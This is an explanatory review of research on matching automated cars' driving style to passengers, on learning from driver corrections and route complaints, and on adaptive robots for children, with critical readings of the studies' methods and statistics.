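Driving style is how a person habitually drives, as distinct from how skilfully. Researchers describe it with measurable features, one of the most common being headway, the gap to the vehicle in front, often given in seconds. A driver travelling at 30 metres per second, 45 metres behind the vehicle in front, has a headway of 1.5 seconds. Other features include acceleration, speed in curves, how far before a junction the driver starts to brake, and how much room she leaves when pulling back in after overtaking.

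Many studies reduce these features to one scale from defensive to aggressive. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, convert each feature to a common scale and average them. However, someone who follows closely but corners slowly may get the same middling average as someone who does both moderately, and a car set to that score would suit only the second driver.

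The most direct way to copy a style is imitation learning. The car records many situations and what the driver did in each, and a program learns to predict her action from the situation. Inverse reinforcement learning also infers the weights behind her actions. Designers who use either method to personalise a car assume that a person wants as a passenger what she chooses as a driver.

People may not want an automated car to drive as they do. A driver knows when she is about to brake, but a passenger finds out only when the car slows. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people found the motion of an automated car more demanding than that of a car they were driving, and other work in which people wanted lower speeds when someone or something else was in control.

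### Riding with a copy of yourself

Basu and colleagues tested the assumption on 15 students. Each student first drove a simulated 9.6-mile route using a steering wheel, pedals and a projection screen. They later returned as passengers and experienced some of the same traffic situations in four versions: their own recorded driving, another participant's, a defensive style and an aggressive one. The researchers changed the scenery, smoothed the steering and avoided the phrase "driving style" so that nobody would recognise their own recording.

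On average, the students gave their highest ratings to a style more defensive than their own (p = 0.012), but the difference was significant in only two of the four tasks. In the task of passing a slowing car and pulling back in, the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving. Nine of the 15 students preferred a different style from their own in at least one task, and the other six rated their own style highest, or joint highest, in all four. The significance test appears to treat each student's choices in the four tasks as coming from different people, which would overstate the evidence.

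The students also rated how closely each version resembled their own driving. In each task, 80 to 93% preferred the version they thought was most like their own, but 46 to 67% misjudged which version was closest. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they *think* they drive.

The same answers could also arise because people who enjoy a ride assume that it resembles their own driving, since they think of themselves as good drivers. In that case, their beliefs about their style would not explain what they like. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by telling passengers, at random, that one of the rides is a recording of their own driving. If they want a car that drives as they think they do, the label should raise their rating of that ride.

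Haselberger and colleagues ran a larger test in a simulator that reproduces some of a car's motion. Of the 42 people who started, ten stopped because of motion sickness. Participants rode on country roads with a passive style that accelerated gently and moved aside for oncoming traffic, a style that held the centre of the lane, a sporty style, and a replay of their own driving. On dry roads, the average relaxation rating was 1.46 for the passive style, 1.04 for the lane-centre style, 0.72 for the replay and 0.50 for the sporty style. Trust and comfort were significantly lower for the replay than for the passive style.

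A replay reproduces a person's mistakes along with her style, and half the participants had never used a driving simulator before. They may have disliked their own clumsy steering rather than the speed and road position they had chosen. Even the plain lane-centre style felt more relaxing than the replay, which fits this explanation. Basu and colleagues had reduced the problem by smoothing the recordings. Only 18% of Haselberger's participants clearly recognised the replay as their own driving.

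### Why other studies found the opposite

Haselberger and colleagues list four studies in which people preferred their own style. In another study, *Should my vehicle drive as I do?*, 35 drivers compared their own style with four typical styles that a clustering program had extracted from recorded drives. Many liked their own style, but not all did, and not in every situation. The great majority also liked certain typical styles.

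Some of the disagreement may come from the alternatives each study offered. Suppose a passenger would ideally like a headway of 2.0 seconds but keeps 1.5 seconds when she drives. If a study offers her only 1.5 seconds or a standard setting of 1.0, she will choose her own style. If another study also offers 2.2 seconds, she will choose that, and her choice will count as evidence that people want a more defensive car, even though her preference is the same in both studies.

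The quality of the copy may also matter. *Should My Vehicle Drive As I Do?* (Käthner, 2017), a set of slides, describes recording one driver overtaking 25 times in the same situation to find a representative manoeuvre. A copy built this way should contain fewer accidental movements than a replay of a single drive. If people like representative copies but dislike raw replays, part of the dispute is about driving errors. No study cited here compared the two kinds of copy on the same people.

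Age may also matter, since Haselberger and colleagues cite two studies in which it affected whether people preferred their own style. An average can also hide people who want opposite corrections. Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) found this with *MAVERIC*, a system that copies someone's driving and then makes the copy more cautious or more aggressive. It represents each driver's style as three numbers. The researchers trained it on 30 people and found the direction those numbers moved as drivers' self-reported aggressiveness rose. They then recorded 24 new people and made each person's copy both more cautious and more aggressive, each time by the equivalent of 15 points on a questionnaire scored from 11 to 55.

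More than a fifth of the 24 people preferred the aggressive version to the plain copy, and more than a quarter preferred the cautious version. Making every copy more cautious, as the average result in Basu's study might suggest, would therefore have been a mistake for some people.

Schrum and colleagues looked for personality traits that could predict which way to adjust the copy. They report that conscientious people preferred a more cautious style than their own. More conscientious people did rate the cautious version higher relative to the copy, and the correlation for perceived competence was 0.71 in magnitude. But according to the printed correlations, they also rated the aggressive version higher relative to the copy. This suggests that they disliked the copy, which gives a car little guidance on which way to adjust. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. Five traits,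 four ratings and two comparisons allow 40 correlations, of which about two would reach the usual significance threshold by chance.

### Choosing which rides to compare

If recorded driving can't show what someone wants as a passenger, the car can ask her to compare rides. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) presents a method in which the program chooses which two rides to compare.

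Suppose the program starts with 1,000 sets of feature weights that might describe the passenger's preferences. For each pair of rides it could show her, it counts how many sets give each ride the higher score. If one ride is both faster and smoother than the other, it scores higher under nearly all the sets, so asking her to choose would reveal almost nothing. If 500 sets give the higher score to a quick ride and 500 to a smooth one, either answer rules out half. The program picks the pair whose less informative answer rules out the most sets.

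In the ideal case, every question splits the remaining sets evenly and every answer is correct. Each answer then halves the number of sets, so ten answers would leave 1/1,024 of the original 1,000, or roughly one.

A thousandth of the possibilities can still cover a wide range of driving. With five features, if only their relative weights matter, four weights are free to vary. If the answers narrow all four equally, each still spans about 18% of its original range, because 0.18 to the fourth power is about a thousandth. The car could estimate roughly how the passenger trades smoothness against time, but it could not predict her choice between two similar rides.

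Errors slow the search. If a passenger gives the answer her weights imply 90% of the time, each answer carries about half as much information as an error-free one, so narrowing the search by the same amount takes about 19 questions. At 73%, the rate for the passenger in the opening example, it takes about 63.

Allowing for errors also creates a problem with the original measure. The program no longer discards a set of weights that an answer contradicts, but lowers the set's score according to how improbable the answer was under those weights. If the program shows her two identical rides, every set of weights predicts a 50% chance of either answer, so every score falls by half whatever she says. The original measure rates this as a perfect question, although the sets keep their relative scores and the program has learned nothing. Bıyık also covers a rule that chooses questions by how much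 information the answer is expected to provide. Under this rule, a pair of identical rides has a value of zero.

Asking a passenger to compare rides avoids the main weakness of copying her driving only if she judges the rides as a passenger. Animations on a screen can show her the gap to the lorry ahead, but she can't feel the braking. Basu and colleagues list the lack of motion as a limitation of their experiment, since it may have affected how passengers perceived speed.

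### Three recent systems

Newer systems use much larger models to vary a car's driving style. *StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) provides real driving recordings with style labels and a test for models that use them. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) summarises each driver's style as a learned vector, or list of numbers. *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the driver a slider for setting the style on a continuous scale. None of the three teams asked passengers how much they liked the ride.

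| System | Driving data | How it represents style | Where it was tested | How it was judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleDrive | Nearly 30,000 scenes from roads in Singapore and the US | One of three labels for each scene | Recorded traffic that doesn't react to the car | A driving score adjusted for style, and distance from the recorded path |
| Drive My Way | 30 people driving 20 scenarios in a simulator | A vector for each driver | A simulator | Driving scores, and ten people's ratings of similarity to the driver |
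| STAGE | People told to vary their style in a simulator | A number from −1 (conservative) to 1 (aggressive) | A simulator with traffic that reacts | Share of the route completed safely, and its own measure of style |

StyleDrive's labels describe scenes rather than people. A set of rules and a model that interprets video each classify a recording as aggressive, normal or conservative. The recording is labelled aggressive if either classifies it that way, but conservative only if both do. Hao and colleagues gave the labels to four existing driving models. Three then scored higher on a style-adjusted measure, which for example allows an aggressive driver 20% more acceleration before it counts as uncomfortable. The best, a version of DiffusionDrive, rose from 79.3 to 84.1.

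Little of that gain came from matching the style to the scene. When the researchers set the same model to drive conservatively in every scene, it still scored 83.9, only 0.2 points less than with the correct labels. Training with the labels may simply have helped it learn to drive. Its predicted paths also came closer to the recorded ones, but the labels were partly based on how the recorded driver had moved, so an "aggressive" label already indicated that the driver had probably gone fast.

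Drive My Way comes closer to learning an individual's style. Each driver fills in a questionnaire about her background and driving habits. One network converts the questionnaire into a vector, and another does the same with recordings of her driving. Training moves the two vectors for the same driver closer together. For a new driver, the system can then produce a vector from the questionnaire alone.

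Wang and colleagues report detailed results for four drivers, two of whom the system had not seen in training. Ten evaluators compared the car's driving with each person's recordings, and their average similarity ratings ranged from 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10. A program also sorted the car's drives into groups of similar drivers. It chose the right group for 92% of drives (11 of 12 test routes) for the two familiar drivers and 83% (10 of 12) for the two new ones. This result doesn't show that the car had captured what distinguishes a driver from others in the same group.

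The system also takes language instructions, such as "I'm tired" or "I'm late for work", which is closer to asking passengers what they want. A language model turns each instruction into weights for safety, efficiency and comfort, along with a preferred speed and a minimum time to collision, and experts review the results before training. The car averaged 7.7 metres per second under aggressive instructions and 6.2 under conservative ones. But nobody asked tired passengers whether a slower ride was what they meant.

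STAGE learns its style value from pairwise comparisons, using the same formula as the Bradley–Terry model. In each comparison, a fixed rule picks the more *aggressive* of two actions, rather than a person picking the one they prefer. The rule adds points for speed and throttle and, when another vehicle is within 20 metres, for closeness and for departing from the lane line. The program therefore learns the designers' definition of aggressive, and the driver sets her preference later by moving the slider.

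In 20 random simulated scenarios, STAGE safely completed 92% of the distance on average, compared with 79% for a similar model limited to three driving styles. Results varied so much between scenarios that 20 are too few to be confident of the difference. Liu and colleagues also report that STAGE followed human styles more closely than the three-style model, but they used STAGE's own style module to calculate the human benchmark, which gives STAGE an advantage.

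They acknowledge that one slider position can seem aggressive in one place and timid in another. The same position might produce full acceleration from a standstill and a slow turn at a junction, so the driver might have to keep adjusting it. Basu's students also wanted different degrees of defensiveness in different tasks, so drivers would still have to adjust a slider that meant the same thing everywhere.

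### Choosing from a menu

A manufacturer can avoid having to infer a driver's preferences by letting the driver choose from a few named styles. By late October 2025, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road, had five speed profiles called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Tesla's release notes described Mad Max as driving faster and changing lanes more often than Hurry.

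A menu of profiles lets people choose a driving style other than their own and change it for a different journey. It needs no recordings and no long series of questions. But each profile combines several features. Three levels each of speed, headway and lane changing would make 27 combinations, so five profiles must leave out at least 22. A driver who wants to arrive quickly without following closely may find that no profile suits her.

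She may also find it hard to tell the middle options on the menu apart. After each ride, Haselberger's participants tried to name the style they had experienced from four choices. They identified the sporty style 80% of the time, but the passive one only 45% and the lane-centre one 34%, when guessing would give 25%. Some drivers may therefore choose an intermediate profile by its name rather than by how it drives. This is less of a problem if they can adjust the driving until it feels right. *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* reports that users could settle on stable preferences for automated driving. They preferred the car to drive more slowly and smoothly than they did, keep closer to the centre of the lane and leave larger gaps.

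### What the owner cannot choose

Soon after Mad Max appeared, some drivers reported that it exceeded speed limits. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, was in contact with Tesla to gather information. The agency added that the person behind the wheel was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. A driver who picks a profile that speeds is therefore responsible for the speeding, even though Tesla decided what the profile does.

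A car that faithfully imitates its owner may also copy the owner's speeding. Schrum and colleagues asked people to drive as they normally would where the limit was 55 miles per hour. Their average speeds ranged from 54.5 at the most cautious end of the study's scale to 78.6 at the most aggressive. A car that accurately copied the fastest drivers would break the law for most of the journey.

A designer could give speeding a negative weight in the reward function, but a strong enough desire to arrive sooner would outweigh any fixed penalty. To prevent this, the designer can exclude illegal options first and let the passenger's preferences rank the rest. MAVERIC's structure would allow this, because its learned model outputs a speed and a following distance, and a conventional controller carries them out and can enforce limits. In the published version, the controller keeps the following distance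 safe but evidently does not hold the car to the speed limit.

Even with illegal options excluded, a driver often has to judge how small a gap to merge into or how long to wait for oncoming traffic. In Drive My Way, an aggressive instruction lowers the minimum time to collision required in the training reward. The car succeeded on 67% of its test routes under aggressive instructions and 72% under conservative ones, in tests where a collision ended the route. Any extra danger falls partly on people in other vehicles, who had no say in the instruction. A very defensive style also inconveniences others, such as drivers queuing behind a car that won't turn left until the road is completely clear.

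If the car learns only from its passenger's comparisons, its reward function will include the alarm of a driver it cuts in front of only as far as she cares about it. Asking her better questions would not fix this, because she doesn't feel that alarm herself. Someone else has to decide how much weight it gets.

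## Assisted driving: learning from takeovers and complaints

Most driver assistance on sale today requires the driver to watch the road and be able to overrule the system at any moment. When she presses a pedal because she dislikes the speed, she is reacting to being driven, so the car can learn from this without assuming that she wants it to drive the way she does. Pressing the pedal also takes no extra time, whereas a series of comparisons would. But drivers press pedals for many reasons, and the car doesn't record which one applied.

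### Why drivers take over

In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) studied 17 Porsche employees who each commuted for a week in a car that controlled its own speed while the driver steered. After every correction, the driver said aloud what had prompted it. Over 4,334 km, the drivers made 3,335 corrections, or one every 1.7 minutes.

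With every driver counted equally, 53.7% of the corrections came from personal preference. Another 27.7% dealt with traffic situations the system wasn't built to handle, such as a red light, and 12.3% fixed errors in the map or sensor data. Drivers made another 2.3% by accident. A program that treated every correction as a preference would be wrong more than 40% of the time.

The reasons for a correction can be hard to tell apart afterwards. In his doctoral thesis, *Optimization and Personalization of Assisted Driving Functions based on Implicit Driver Feedback*, Schwager (2026) trained programs to sort the recorded corrections by reason. The best one did well overall, but it confused drivers who braked before a turn to give way with drivers who wanted to take the turn more slowly, because the recordings contained too little information about the surrounding traffic.

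A driver who doesn't intervene isn't necessarily content. A driver stuck behind a lorry can't ask for more speed, so Schwager left such stretches out when he calculated how often people intervened. Drivers may also put up with a mismatch that is too small to bother correcting. Of the 17 commuters, 13 agreed that they were satisfied with the system whenever they left it alone, and the other four were neutral or dissatisfied.

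Schwager then checked whether a driver's corrections were regular enough to support a general rule, such as "take roundabouts faster". Drivers sped up on 66.3% of the roundabouts where they could have, and slowed down on 1.4%. But only four of the 17 drivers did the same thing at least 90% of the time. Drivers were more consistent at particular places. For example, a driver might speed up at one bend every morning but make no correction at a similar bend. Schwager therefore decided to adjust the speed separately for each driver at each location.

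### From a pedal press to a new speed

The standard controller uses a map and never exceeds the legal limit by itself. It slows early enough to reach a lower limit exactly at the sign, speeds up only after passing a higher one, and slows for bends. The driver can override it with the pedals, or use a lever to change the *set speed*, the car's target speed on open road. The standard controller does not store these corrections, so a commuter has to repeat them the next day.

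Replaying the driver's pedal presses would be a poor way to remember them. She presses only after noticing that the speed is wrong, so her correction comes late, and she tends to press harder than necessary out of annoyance. In one recorded case, a driver who wanted to slow down later and more smoothly pressed the accelerator four times in a row. This made the ride jerky, which the driver presumably didn't want either. According to Schwager, the only definite information in a correction is where it happened and whether the driver wanted to go faster or slower.

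His algorithm makes up for the delay by stretching the correction backwards along the road. Each point d of a correction that ends at d_end moves to

d′ = d − 0.5 × (d_end − d)

If the driver corrected the speed between 100 m and 160 m along the road, the algorithm moves the start of the correction back by half its length, to 70 m, and leaves the end at 160 m. It can't move the start further than the car travels in three seconds, about 58 m at 70 km/h. It extends the correction less near sharp bends, because it might otherwise erase braking that the bend requires.

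The moved correction may no longer match the speed just before it. Suppose the car was slowing down, from 76 km/h at 70 m to 72 km/h at 100 m, where the driver pressed the pedal. The stretched correction would begin at 70 m with a speed of 72 km/h, which is 4 km/h below the car's actual speed there. The algorithm therefore adds 4 km/h at the start of the correction, 2 km/h halfway along, and nothing at the end.

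It then averages the correction with the old speed, in case the driver overreacted, and smooths the result. If the controller's speed was 70 km/h and the driver went at 80, the next drive uses 75. If she corrects it to 80 again, the drive after that uses 77.5. The gap halves after each correction for a driver who wants 80, while one who wanted 75 but pressed too hard gets 75 on the next drive.

Either driver could have made the same press, and the algorithm treats them alike. Schwager chose the stretch factor by looking at the speeds the algorithm produced from example corrections, because he had no formula for working out which speed a driver had in mind. A poor guess matters less if the driver notices it and minds enough to correct it on the next trip.

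The algorithm copies changes to the set speed without averaging, on the grounds that people choose a number on a lever more deliberately than they press a pedal. If a driver changes the set speed within four seconds of entering a road section with a new speed limit, the algorithm applies the new speed to that whole section.

### What 43 drivers made of it

Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tested the algorithm in a simulator with a moving platform. Of the 46 Porsche employees who took part, 43 gave usable results. After two practice drives on a 4.5 km country road, they drove the route twice with the standard controller, correcting it as they liked, and once without corrections, then rated the controller. Next, they drove with the learning version, which had already been updated from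 their second corrected drive. They again drove twice with corrections and once without, and the controller was updated after each corrected drive.

| Measure | Standard controller | Learning version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the system (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with its speeds (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Time under any correction | 54.68% | 22.97% |
| Time under a pedal correction | 22.32% | 12.04% |
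| Time under a changed set speed | 39.76% | 12.42% |

Satisfaction with the system rose for 34 people, fell for six and stayed the same for three. All the differences in the table were statistically significant.

The drop in correction time reflects both the reuse of drivers' speed settings and better inference of their preferences. A changed set speed counts as a correction for as long as it stays in force, so if a driver adds 5 km/h at the start of a long straight, the whole straight counts as correction time. When the learning version adds the 5 km/h itself on the next drive, the straight no longer counts, because only new changes do. This saves the driver effort, but the car has only reused a speed setting she gave it. Pedal corrections are a better test of the inference, and time spent on them fell by 46%, compared with 69% for changed set speeds.

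Every participant tried the standard controller first, because the learning version needed the corrections they made while using it. Later ratings might therefore be higher just because people had got used to the simulator. Schwager thinks this effect was small, since participants completed five drives before giving their first rating. He adds that a buyer would meet the two versions in the same order. This makes the test realistic, but it doesn't show how much of any improvement in ratings came from the controller's learning rather than the driver's practice.

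Practice is a weaker explanation for the drop in corrections, because within each version people corrected slightly more on the second drive than on the first. Some told the operator they had wanted to watch the system before interfering. The ratings are easier to doubt, because participants also knew the systems adapted to them in some way. A second group that drove and rated the standard controller twice would show how much ratings rise when the controller has learned nothing.

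The slight rise also means that almost all of the improvement came with the first update. The learning version updated itself again between its two corrected drives, but the average correction time didn't fall further. Participants may have held back from correcting the car on the first of those drives, or kept finding new things to change. Sessions were planned to last an hour, to limit tiredness and motion sickness, so the study can't show whether corrections would eventually stop.

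Even if they did, drivers would not necessarily be happier. On the road, commuters who corrected the car more often per minute were clearly less satisfied with it (a rank correlation of −0.60). The simulator study had more than twice as many participants and found a link in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.096 for satisfaction with the system). Schwager suggests that other things also affected satisfaction, including how the car communicates with its driver.

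### Accidental lessons and unexplained speeds

Four participants made corrections they hadn't intended, for instance by pushing the lever the wrong way. The system learned these like any others, and the drivers found them irritating to undo. Undoing a mistake takes work because the system averages each new speed with the one it used before. Suppose a driver's foot slips and the car reaches 90 km/h where it normally does 70. The next drive uses 80. If she brings it back to 70 each time, the following drives use 75 and then 72.5. To restore 70 in a single step, she would have to slow from 80 to 60.

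Schwager's full design has two safeguards that the simulator study left out. A program would first discard corrections that seem to have nothing to do with preference. The car would then adapt only after the driver had made the same correction at the same place on several trips. An accidental push of the lever is unlikely to recur at the same bend, so the second safeguard should catch most accidental corrections that get past the first. But a driver who meant her correction would also have to repeat it for several days before the car adapted.

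Drivers complained more often about the car's lack of communication, which 12 of the 43 criticised. The display might show a speed limit and a set speed of 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower because the driver had pressed a pedal several minutes earlier. Eight people said they wanted an icon or a line of text to explain the difference. Some participants worked out that the system was learning from them, but many thought they were comparing two fixed styles.

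This seems to have reduced support for the learning version. Only three people preferred the standard controller's speeds, but six were more satisfied with the standard system as a whole. Several drivers gave the missing explanations as their main reason for rating the standard system higher even though they liked its speeds less.

Schwager recommends a dashboard symbol wherever the speed has been learned, a notice at the start of a trip if any speeds have changed, and a proper explanation when the owner first switches the feature on. Explanations would make the car less confusing, but they could also change the evidence it receives. A driver who knows that the car will adopt only half of her correction may deliberately speed up by 10 km/h to teach it the 5 km/h increase she wants. If she presses because she knows the car is learning, averaging will give her too little. The factor of one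 half was meant for people who press out of irritation, and might need to change once they press to teach the car.

Explanations also matter for a legal reason. The most common preference correction on the road was changing the set speed on a straight, usually to slightly above the limit. With the standard controller, a driver has to decide to speed each time, but the learning version can repeat her earlier choice without a new decision from her, and she might not notice unless the display shows it.

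### Complaints about a route

A complaint can apply more widely than a pedal press, which concerns one stretch of road, because someone who finds a street too noisy will probably dislike other noisy streets. *User-Driven Adaptation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used complaints to learn how people weigh travel time, scenery (including quiet and greenery) and road condition when an automated car chooses a route. The car scored each route with a weighted sum of the three features, starting with equal weights.

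Twenty people watched videos of simulated rides. On each of three maps they first saw the route that the program recommended and could complain of noise, bumps or distance, or just say that they disliked the road. They then watched and rated the other three routes. After each complaint, the program looked for new weights that did well on three counts:

1. They should stay close to the old weights, because the researchers assume that people's preferences change in small steps.
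2. The best route under the new weights should avoid the places the person complained about. Failing this carries the largest penalty.
3. The feature behind the complaint should gain weight. "Excessive noise" should raise scenery, and "excessive bumpiness" should raise road condition.

The third penalty shrinks gradually as a value approaches its target. With settings in the range the researchers describe, a complaint about noise might require scenery to rise from 0.33 to 0.48. Leaving it at 0.33 would incur the full penalty, 0.40 a little over half of it, and 0.48 none. The program multiplies each of the three penalties by a constant that sets its importance, then adds them. In the appendix's formula, the first penalty has a minus sign that would reward large changes instead of small ones. This is presumably a misprint, since it contradicts the stated aim.

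To find good weights, the program uses a *genetic algorithm*, a search method loosely modelled on evolution. It starts with random sets of weights and scores each one. Sets with higher scores are more likely to go through to the next round, where the program swaps some weights between pairs of sets. It then makes small random changes, raising one weight and lowering the others to keep the total the same. The search ends after a fixed number of rounds or when the best score stops improving.

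With only three weights, the program could have tried every combination. Li, Zhang and colleagues first tested the method in 2023, in *Preference Adaptation*, on a simulated delivery robot with no human users. They checked all 171 combinations in steps of 0.05, which took about 35 seconds because the robot had to plan a new path for each. The number of combinations grows quickly with more features, so a search that samples them becomes more useful.

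### A similarity score that started high

After the last map, participants stated how much each feature mattered to them, and Zhang and colleagues compared these weights with the program's. The median similarity was 0.926 before any complaints, when everyone's weights were still equal. It rose to 0.982 after the first map, 0.988 after the second and 0.990 after the third.

The measure, cosine similarity, depends on the angle between two sets of weights and equals 1 when their proportions match. It can be high even when people disagree quite a lot. Someone who weights the three features 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a similarity of 0.94 to someone who weights them equally, and even someone who cares about only one feature has a similarity of 0.58 to that person. A program with no information about its users could therefore score above 0.9 for most of them, which left little room for improvement. The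 angle behind the median score still shrank from about 22° to 8°, which is not trivial, but the scores alone don't show whether anyone got a better route.

Nearly the same similarity score can accompany the right route or the wrong one. In one robot simulation, the simulated user's true weights were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the program stopped at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The similarity was only 0.93, but the robot was already taking the path that was best under the true weights, so the user had nothing left to complain about. With human participants, the median similarity was 0.926, but only four of the 20 ranked the recommendation first.

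People's stated weights are also an unreliable standard. Participants gave their weights before and after the experiment, and only seven of the 20 gave identical weights both times. For five, the similarity between the two answers was below 0.9, lower than the program's typical score before it had learned anything. The study compared the program's final weights with the later answers, which people gave after watching 12 videos and making their complaints. Someone who has just objected to noise three times may rate quiet highly because she has discovered that she cares about it, or because she wants to be consistent.

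The participants' reactions to the routes are better evidence. Complaints fell from 20 on the first map to 11 on the second and two on the third, while the number of people who ranked the recommended route first rose from four to 12 to 19. But the maps differed, and no comparison group kept equal weights throughout, so the improvement may have come from the later maps being easier. Participants rated all four routes on every map, so their ratings could help to settle this by showing how the equal-weights route would have done on the second and third.

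The results may not carry over to real journeys. The videos lasted between 40 and 80 seconds and participants didn't actually have to get anywhere, so a longer route barely inconvenienced them. They could see that a road was rough but couldn't feel it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have given too little thought to travel time.

### Lasting change or a wrong starting point

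Both teams present their systems as adapting continually to the user, and Zhang and colleagues write specifically about preferences that change over time. Neither experiment required the system to follow such a change, so both systems could have succeeded with users whose preferences stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues call the equal weights "outdated", but the researchers chose them as a default, and no participant had reported holding them. In the simulator, the controller began with Porsche's standard speeds and moved towards each driver's own.

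One participant in the route study did change their mind substantially, with a similarity below 0.5 between their two answers. They disliked long routes at first, but gave much more weight to comfort after seeing how noisy and bumpy the short ones could be. They may always have disliked noise and bumps and only just learned which routes had them, so even this change may not be preference drift.

The assumption of small steps also suits gradual change better than a bad starting point. In the hardest case that Li and colleagues illustrate, the starting weights had a similarity of only 0.23 to the true ones. The first complaint raised it to 0.28, and the program needed two more complaints to find the right path. For 14 of 171 starting points, the first update led to a path that the simulated user valued less than the old one. A new parent who suddenly wants a much gentler ride would also start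 from badly wrong weights and would have to complain several times.

Neither system records the circumstances that might explain a correction. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who wants the quickest route on most days and a scenic one on holiday. A program with a single set of weights would still favour scenic routes after the holiday. The Porsche algorithm keeps a separate speed for every stretch of road, but it doesn't keep separate speeds for rain or for mornings when the driver is late.

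The system would also miss a real change in preference until it was large enough for the driver to act on. If she gradually becomes more cautious, she may tolerate last year's speeds for months, and the car will treat the lack of corrections as approval. Its stored preferences reflect her last correction, so they can lag well behind her current ones.

To test whether such a system can follow lasting change, researchers would have to leave it with commuters until they stopped correcting it, then watch for places where corrections began again. A few trips would not be enough. Schwager describes a driver who sped up at one spot on two trips out of four. If those had been the last two, the driver's preference would have seemed to change, but two corrections scattered at random over four trips fall on the last two one time in six. Drivers also tend to correct less on their first trip, which makes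 this false pattern more likely. Five corrections in a row would be more convincing, since a driver who intervenes at random on half her trips would produce them only one time in 32. But a driver whose preference had changed would have to correct the old speed by hand on all five trips to provide that evidence.

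## Home robots: adapting to people over weeks

A driver can press a pedal when she no longer likes how her car drives, but a five-year-old doing sums with a robot is unlikely to say that the sums have become too easy, and may just wander off. The robot has to work out from the child's play that she has changed, and her parents wanted it to bring about some of that change.

*Social robots* help people by talking, gesturing and playing with them. They can vary how hard a task is, how much help they give, and the tone and timing of what they say. To judge the result, they can record answers, speech, gaze, facial expression and whether the person stays. None of these is a direct report of a preference, since a child who leaves after ten minutes may be bored or may be leaving for dinner.

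### A robot that sets the difficulty

In *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism*, Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues (2019) put a tabletop robot called Kiwi in the homes of 17 autistic children aged three to seven. The children played tablet games, mostly early maths, to help Kiwi return to its planet. If a child put too few crystals in a box, Kiwi gave a hint at one of four levels, from repeating the total needed to saying how many more to add.

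The program chose the difficulty by *Q-learning*, a method that keeps a score for each action in each situation (or "state") and updates it after every attempt. The state was which of ten games the child was playing, and the action was one of five difficulty levels, so the program had 50 scores to learn. The reward equalled the level if the child made five or fewer mistakes, and minus the level if she made more.

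Suppose a child stays within the limit 95% of the time at level 3 and 80% of the time at level 4. The average reward is 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 2.7 at level 3 and 4 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 2.4 at level 4, so the program should settle on level 3. If practice raises her success at level 4 to 90%, the average reward there rises to 3.2, making it the better choice. The program can discover this only by trying level 4 again, and its old scores for that level will pull down its estimate. The program used a separate set of 40 scores to choose hints, with a reward designed to favour the least help the child needed.

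The robot Kiwi stayed in each home for 41 days on average. The difficulty scores took more than 100 games to begin to settle, or about ten sessions at the usual pace. Children completed about 14 sessions on average, so the program spent most of its stay finding the right level. Two children played too few games for their scores to begin to settle, and the first two families have no adaptation data because the system was unfinished.

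All 16 children who took the final maths test improved, by about seven points on each of two scales where 100 is roughly average. But the study had no comparison group, and every child was also in full-time education and therapy. Clabaugh and colleagues argue that autistic children differ too much from one another for a conventional trial, so each child should be compared with their own earlier performance. That comparison can show that a child improved, but not that Kiwi caused the improvement.

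The gains are even weaker evidence about the adaptation. According to the paper, neither the difficulty nor the hints settled for one child, who still gained 15 points on one scale and 12 on the other, both among the five largest gains on their scales. (The paper lists 129 games for this child in one place and 592 in another, so it may contain a mix-up between two children.) Another child found even the hardest level too easy, which no learning method could have fixed.

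### A story for each child

Park, Grover and colleagues (2019) ran a stronger test in schools, with 67 children aged four to six who were learning English or growing up bilingual (*A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*). A robot called Tega told 22 of the children stories chosen by a policy it learned separately for each child. Another 22 heard the robot tell stories from a fixed curriculum, and 23 had no robot. Both robot groups had six to eight weekly sessions.

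Tega told a picture-book story, asked the child questions about it and then invited her to retell it. The program treated each sentence as an action and sorted sentences into six kinds, by whether they contained a word new to the child and whether their grammar was below, at or above her level. The state combined how she answered questions (five possibilities, including no answer) with how expressive her face was (four bands). This gave 20 states, and the program had to learn a score for each kind of sentence in each state, 120 in all.

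The reward was the average of an engagement score and a learning score, each on a scale from −100 to 100. A child who answered a question with a very expressive face earned 100 for engagement. If her retelling then included nothing from the sentence, she got −100 for learning and the total was 0. If she answered with a blank face (25) but reused a new word in a difficult sentence (100), the total was 62.5.

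Tega also kept a list of the words each child knew and added any new ones the child used in a retelling, so a word that was new in March could count as familiar in April. This is a good way to follow a learner, because a rule such as "include one new word" can stay the same while the stories get harder.

The researchers tested the children on 25 unusual words, such as "donned", that they had added to four of the stories. At the start, all three groups scored at about chance, getting roughly three answers in four wrong. Afterwards the error rate was 75% without a robot, 61% with the fixed curriculum and 51% with the personalised stories. The ten-point gap between the robot groups amounts to two or three words and was statistically significant (p = 0.028). Two children in the fixed-curriculum group moved away before the end. The abstract also reports better grammar in the personalised group,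 but there are no figures for this in the results section.

It isn't clear that the learned policies produced the gain. The 120 scores were based on an average of fewer than four observations each, and the policies were still changing when the trial ended. Different children's policies agreed on the best action in only 21% of states. Park and colleagues take this as strong evidence of personalisation, but two policies would have agreed in about 17% of states if the program had picked one of the six actions at random in every state.

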